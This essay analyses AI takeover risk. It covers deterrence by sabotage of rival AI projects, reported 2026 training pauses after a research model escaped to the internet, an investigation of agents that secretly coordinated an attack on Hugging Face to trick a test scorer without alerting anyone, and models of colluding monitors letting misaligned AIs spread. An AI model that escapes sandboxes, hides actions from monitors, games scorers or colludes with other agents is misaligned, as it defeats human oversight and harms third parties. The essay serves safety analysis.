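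Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Testers could also consider how a system behaves, or how much of its supply chain still needs people. They can measure that need for people without testing the AI, for example by having a power company count its technicians.

### States that threaten each other's projects

A government that expects a rival's AI to overtake it faces much the same choice as the humans in the two-round example. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

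A country would risk much less by sabotage than by war, so a threat of sabotage might be easier to believe. If sabotage worked, it would slow the leader down and prevent the shift in power that makes war attractive. It would also slow the growth of AI's capabilities relative to humanity's, whichever country was building the AI.

But governments would have to agree on what counts as going too far. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better algorithm. If self-amplification can start before progress visibly speeds up, a state that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Sytsma's simulations support this, since restrictions rarely worked against a self-reinforcing lead once the leader was five times as rich. A state that acts early may instead attack a harmless project. The threat of attack could also encourage each side to hide its computers or spread them out, which would make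 an escaped AI harder to find.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models for safety reasons. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was also still on hold.

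In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally after an escape attempt in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI restarted both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses show that a leading developer will halt valuable work without waiting for a catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence that it would accept a long halt. If capability doubles every four months, losing 11 days of progress sets a developer back about 6%, and losing two weeks sets it back about 8%. A company with a four-month lead would have its advantage over a rival that kept going shrink from a factor of 2 to about 1.9. If it paused for a year, it would miss three doublings and end up well behind. PYMNTS contrasted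 OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration, and a company that stops alone has to expect its competitors to continue.

In Mohseni's model, humans halt to stop AI from becoming too powerful, whereas OpenAI paused to make it safer to continue. It restarted once it had fixed the problems it found, although its models were no less capable than before. OpenAI paused in September because of what an AI model did, so the decision didn't depend on a capability test. But an AI model with the goal of continuing its training would still have a reason to hide escape attempts.

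OpenAI also relied on AI to decide when it was safe to restart training. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy route that agents could take undetected by its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

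## Whether humanity and AI would act as two sides

When OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways that other agents might escape, it had AI working on the human side. A war between humanity and AI could also have AI systems on both sides, and perhaps people on both sides too. The imbalance of power would depend on which people and AI systems joined each side.

The same gap between AI and unaided people can produce very different odds, depending on which side the AI systems take and whether they cooperate. Suppose all the world's AI systems together have a strength of 100, and people without AI have a strength of 1. In the ratio form with a decisiveness of 2, the AI systems would win 99.99% of the time if they all fought people together. If a tenth of them sided with people, the strengths would be 90 and 11, and the hostile AI systems would win about 98.5% of the time. If half of them sided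 with people, the odds would be about even. If a tenth sided with people and the rest were split into nine groups of 10 that refused to help one another, the human side would be stronger than any single group.

### Why AI systems might combine, and why they might not

Copies of the same model are the most likely allies. They have the same abilities and similar dispositions, so each can predict fairly well what the others will do. They could also communicate much faster than people. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that people exchange roughly a word a second, while computers could send each other a neural network's internal states at terabytes per second. Large companies and empires waste much of their effort because messages get garbled and staff pursue their own interests. Millidge thinks a large AI organisation might avoid most of this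 waste.

Copies might also be better at keeping secrets. If 1,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of exposing a scheme, at least one probably would, but if 1,000 copies always made the same choice, the risk would stay at 0.1%. The drawback is that anyone who found an offer that won over one copy could use it to win over all of them.

Copies of the same model can have different goals. Two copies are competitors if they work for rival companies and each is told to maximise its own company's profits. Copies that each aim to finish their own task may also compete for computing time.

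AI systems from different developers could still find common interests, such as not being shut down. Goldstein describes how they might learn to act together, beginning with labour strikes at companies that employ AI workers and then pooling money for research that benefits AI systems in general. They could settle disagreements by online vote and use cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. Mutual protection might grow into a tax-funded police force. Goldstein also thinks AI systems could fight a war without a government of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised AI systems might fight as guerrillas, especially in a country with weak political institutions.

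Many of these steps would be visible, so people would have time to respond. An AI could enjoy the gains of a strike without taking the risk of joining it, as human workers sometimes do. AI systems would also have trouble knowing whom to trust. A developer could test its systems by having another AI pose as a conspirator, and a system that suspected this would be wary of any offer of alliance.

A group can act as one without central command. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check who else does, the rest benefit from joining. He counts even this as a singleton, which can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a democracy does.

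### One dominant AI or several

AI systems wouldn't need to form an alliance if one of them had already defeated the others. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first project to get far enough ahead might well defeat its rivals. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), sets out Bostrom's reasons and replies to them.

One reason is that the parts of a single AI would share its goals, so it could expand without the waste and disloyalty of a large human organisation. The parts would have no motive to leak its methods to rivals, and a rival that discovered the methods anyway would need time to adopt them. Bostrom also thinks an AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a government to use it. One difference, mentioned in Dialogue Review, is that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of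 doubling it. An AI that valued twice the resources exactly twice as much would be indifferent to that bet, and would take it if the odds were slightly better.

Wu replies that an AI with several goals might not find world domination the best way to achieve them. Even if it did, its rivals could make their own discoveries instead of stealing the AI's, and it couldn't disable projects it didn't know about. Discoveries also take time to turn into power. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, seven years after German chemists discovered nuclear fission. Rivals need only enough technology to resist, which Wu thinks usually takes less time to develop than the technology to dominate.

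These replies show that a single dominant AI is not inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Wu's last point also depends on defence being quicker than attack, and either can be quicker in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of lag, attack and defence times.

Millidge goes further and leans towards expecting several powerful AIs. To pull far ahead of its rivals, a leading AI would have to double its capability in much less time than its lead over them. If training each successor takes three to six months and the leader is six months ahead, it can train only one or two successors in that time. He also expects weaker AIs to combine against the strongest, as people do in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*.

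A leader with a strength of 5 has about a 74% chance of winning against either of two rivals with a strength of 3 each, but only 41% against both together (again with a decisiveness of 2). It would need a strength of 10 to have a 74% chance against both. The rivals therefore have until the leader doubles in strength to form an alliance, though each may hope that the other will do the fighting. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth could leave them too little time, and calls confident predictions on the subject foolhardy.

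### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 provided some of the first evidence about how large numbers of AI agents cooperate outside a planned experiment. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

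Many of the agents had been working on tasks that turned out to be impossible. They aimed to find clues on Hugging Face's computers that would help them trick the test's automatic scorer into passing them anyway. METR used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents (an agent could have several motives). The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

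The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and some recipients delegated parts of their work to others. The agents developed conventions for asking others to wait, vetoing a plan and naming an owner for shared resources. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started signing their messages cryptographically.

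The conventions didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. Another reacted furiously when it found that someone had changed its work after it had asked everyone to wait.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. Several of them thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did, which makes their sacrifice weaker evidence of loyalty. However, METR noticed no free-riding, and agents often shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks.

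Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. This fits the idea that similar copies can keep a secret.

It is much weaker evidence that different kinds of AI would cooperate. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the same investigation, that the main model was one OpenAI used internally. The company's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one model, and all came from one developer. They also had an unusually good reason to cooperate, because a trick that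 fooled the scorer for one agent would probably work for the rest. If only one agent could have passed, they might have kept their discoveries to themselves.

The attack also does not show that the agents had a lasting common purpose. Early on 12 July, a large group of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because of some outside process. Activity on the message board soon declined. METR found that the agents shared an interest in passing a test, but it did not find a plan to gain power over people. However, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

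Habits of cooperation may outlast the agents that develop them. OpenAI has said its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR found that a later group of agents rediscovered the July board and adopted its system for signing messages. The later agents learned how the earlier ones had worked together, whether or not the two groups had the same goals.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. Even if the reader is right, agents that cooperate whenever it helps them could do a lot of damage together. But to hold on to a victory over humanity, they would have to keep cooperating after the task that united them ended.

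### People with AI of their own

An AI that turned against people would also face the AI systems that stayed on their side. Suppose the rogue AI has a capability of 1,000, people without AI have 1, and the best AI that people can trust has 500. With equal resources, the rogue AI is only twice as strong as the human side. If the trusted AI runs on ten times as many chips, the human side is five times as strong as the rogue AI and has about a 96% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 2. If both AIs kept improving at the same rate, these odds would stay the same, even as unaided people fell further behind every year.

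The important gap in such a conflict is between rogue AI and people with AI they can trust. It could widen if making AI trustworthy takes time. If capability doubles every four months, four months of extra safety testing leaves the human side's AI half as capable as it would have been without the delay. People may also have to let their AI respond to an attack that takes minutes without asking them first, because approving every response would lose much of the AI's speed. They would then rely completely on its loyalty.

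That loyalty is hard to check. The trusted AI might come from the same company as the rogue one, or from a company that uses similar training methods, so both could have the flaw that turned one against people. METR faced a form of this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The agents' records were far too long for a few people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that it would have been hard to tell if the model was misleading them.

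Mohseni shows how using AI systems to police each other could suddenly stop working. In his model, aligned AIs leave some of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and so tend to grow faster. Suppose aligned AIs leave people a fifth, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 80% of what those have. A misaligned AI can then expect to lose 40%, which is more than the fifth it gains by giving people nothing, so misaligned AIs gradually die out.

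But if the monitors come from the same population, and misaligned monitors never report anyone, misaligned AIs are caught less often as they become more common. When half the population is misaligned, the chance of being caught falls to a quarter and the expected loss to 20%, which just cancels the gain. Beyond that point, misaligned AIs spread until they take over. If aligned monitors catch only 30% of misaligned AIs, the tipping point falls from half the population to a sixth. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

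### Dominance by a few people

An AI that does exactly what its owners want can still be dangerous to everyone else. Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party in his model is the people who control it. His term "alignment" then refers to how much those people care about the rest of humanity.

His result about leverage leads to a similar problem even when the AI has its own goals. Suppose an AI with an independence of 0.4 needs an input that any of ten identical groups of people could supply. Like the interchangeable doctors, the groups would undercut one another and gain nothing. But if the ten formed a cartel, they could ask for up to 60% of resources. The cartel would have leverage because the AI couldn't buy the input elsewhere, but people outside the cartel would have none.

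ASML, the only company that builds the machines for printing the finest circuits, has this kind of position today. If AI depended on people only for those machines, ASML or a government that controlled it would have the leverage, and a farmer in Kenya would get nothing from it unless the company or government chose to share. Mohseni computes an example in which a small group controls what the AI needs. Until the AI is almost independent, the group stays at least as well off as before AI, even if the AI cares nothing for people. To stay that well off, everyone else needs a highly aligned AI much earlier. Restricting advanced chips to a few owners might therefore preserve some human control over AI while leaving most people with no control over the owners.

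A small group with obedient AI might find it easier to dominate humanity than an AI acting alone would. The group would start with legal authority, property and human allies, and it would have fewer disagreements to settle than humanity as a whole. Past rulers have depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because its leaders' forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Replacing such people with AI systems that always obeyed would remove this protection.

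Bostrom recognised that a state, an elite group or even an individual could use a decisive technological lead to form a singleton. To make its rule last, such a group would have to arrange for successors and avoid splitting over who gave the AI its orders. Its AI would also have to stay obedient as it became more capable, or the group would lose power along with everyone else. If the AI did stay obedient, some humans would have complete dominance over the rest of humanity.

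### Would several AIs be safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several competing AIs would probably be safer for people than a single dominant one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

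Wu adds that rival AIs might stop one another from wiping people out if they thought a competitor would gain more from it than they would. Having several AIs would also give people more chances to learn from mistakes. Millidge notes that a badly designed AI can be replaced by a better one if it hasn't already taken control of everything, whereas a single dominant AI has to be designed correctly the first time.

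If each AI has a 10% chance of being friendly, how safe people are depends on how many friendly AIs they need. With 20 independent AIs, there is an 88% chance that at least one is friendly, a 32% chance that at least three are, and a 4% chance that at least five are. If people needed five friendly AIs out of 20 to survive, they would be safer with a single AI and its 10% chance of being friendly. The 20 AIs probably wouldn't be independent, either. If they all shared a training method that either worked or didn't, they would all be friendly or all hostile, and having more AIs wouldn't improve the odds.

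If defence were easy, one friendly AI could protect people from other AIs. Millidge expects that other AIs could contain a rogue one if attack has no great advantage and enough of them are aligned. But if any AI could make a disease that killed everyone, each additional hostile AI would increase the danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and accept that a high enough risk of such wars could make a single AI the safer choice.

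Competition could also weaken an AI's good intentions. If a selfish AI doubles in size every year and a friendly one grows by only 80% because it gives a fifth of its resources to people, the selfish one will be nearly three times as large after ten years and about 100 times as large after 44. A single AI with no rivals wouldn't face this pressure. Bostrom counts this among the advantages of a good singleton, along with an end to arms races. His main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, no other society is left to resist it or take in its refugees.

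Powerful rivals sometimes cooperate at the expense of a weaker party. Russia, Prussia and Austria were competitors in the late eighteenth century, but they agreed to divide Poland among themselves until nothing was left of it. Millidge suggests that evenly matched AIs might escape a stalemate by agreeing to share out resources according to their power. People would then get very little unless they had something to offer or one of the AIs cared about them.

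As AI improves, people can offer a smaller share of a coalition's strength. If people have 1 unit of strength, all AI systems together have 100, and a tenth of that AI strength sides with people, then people supply 1 of the coalition's 11 units. If AI became a hundred times as strong and people stayed the same, they would supply 1 of 1,001. Their allies would no longer need them, so people would depend on those allies' goodwill even if no AI ever dominated the others.
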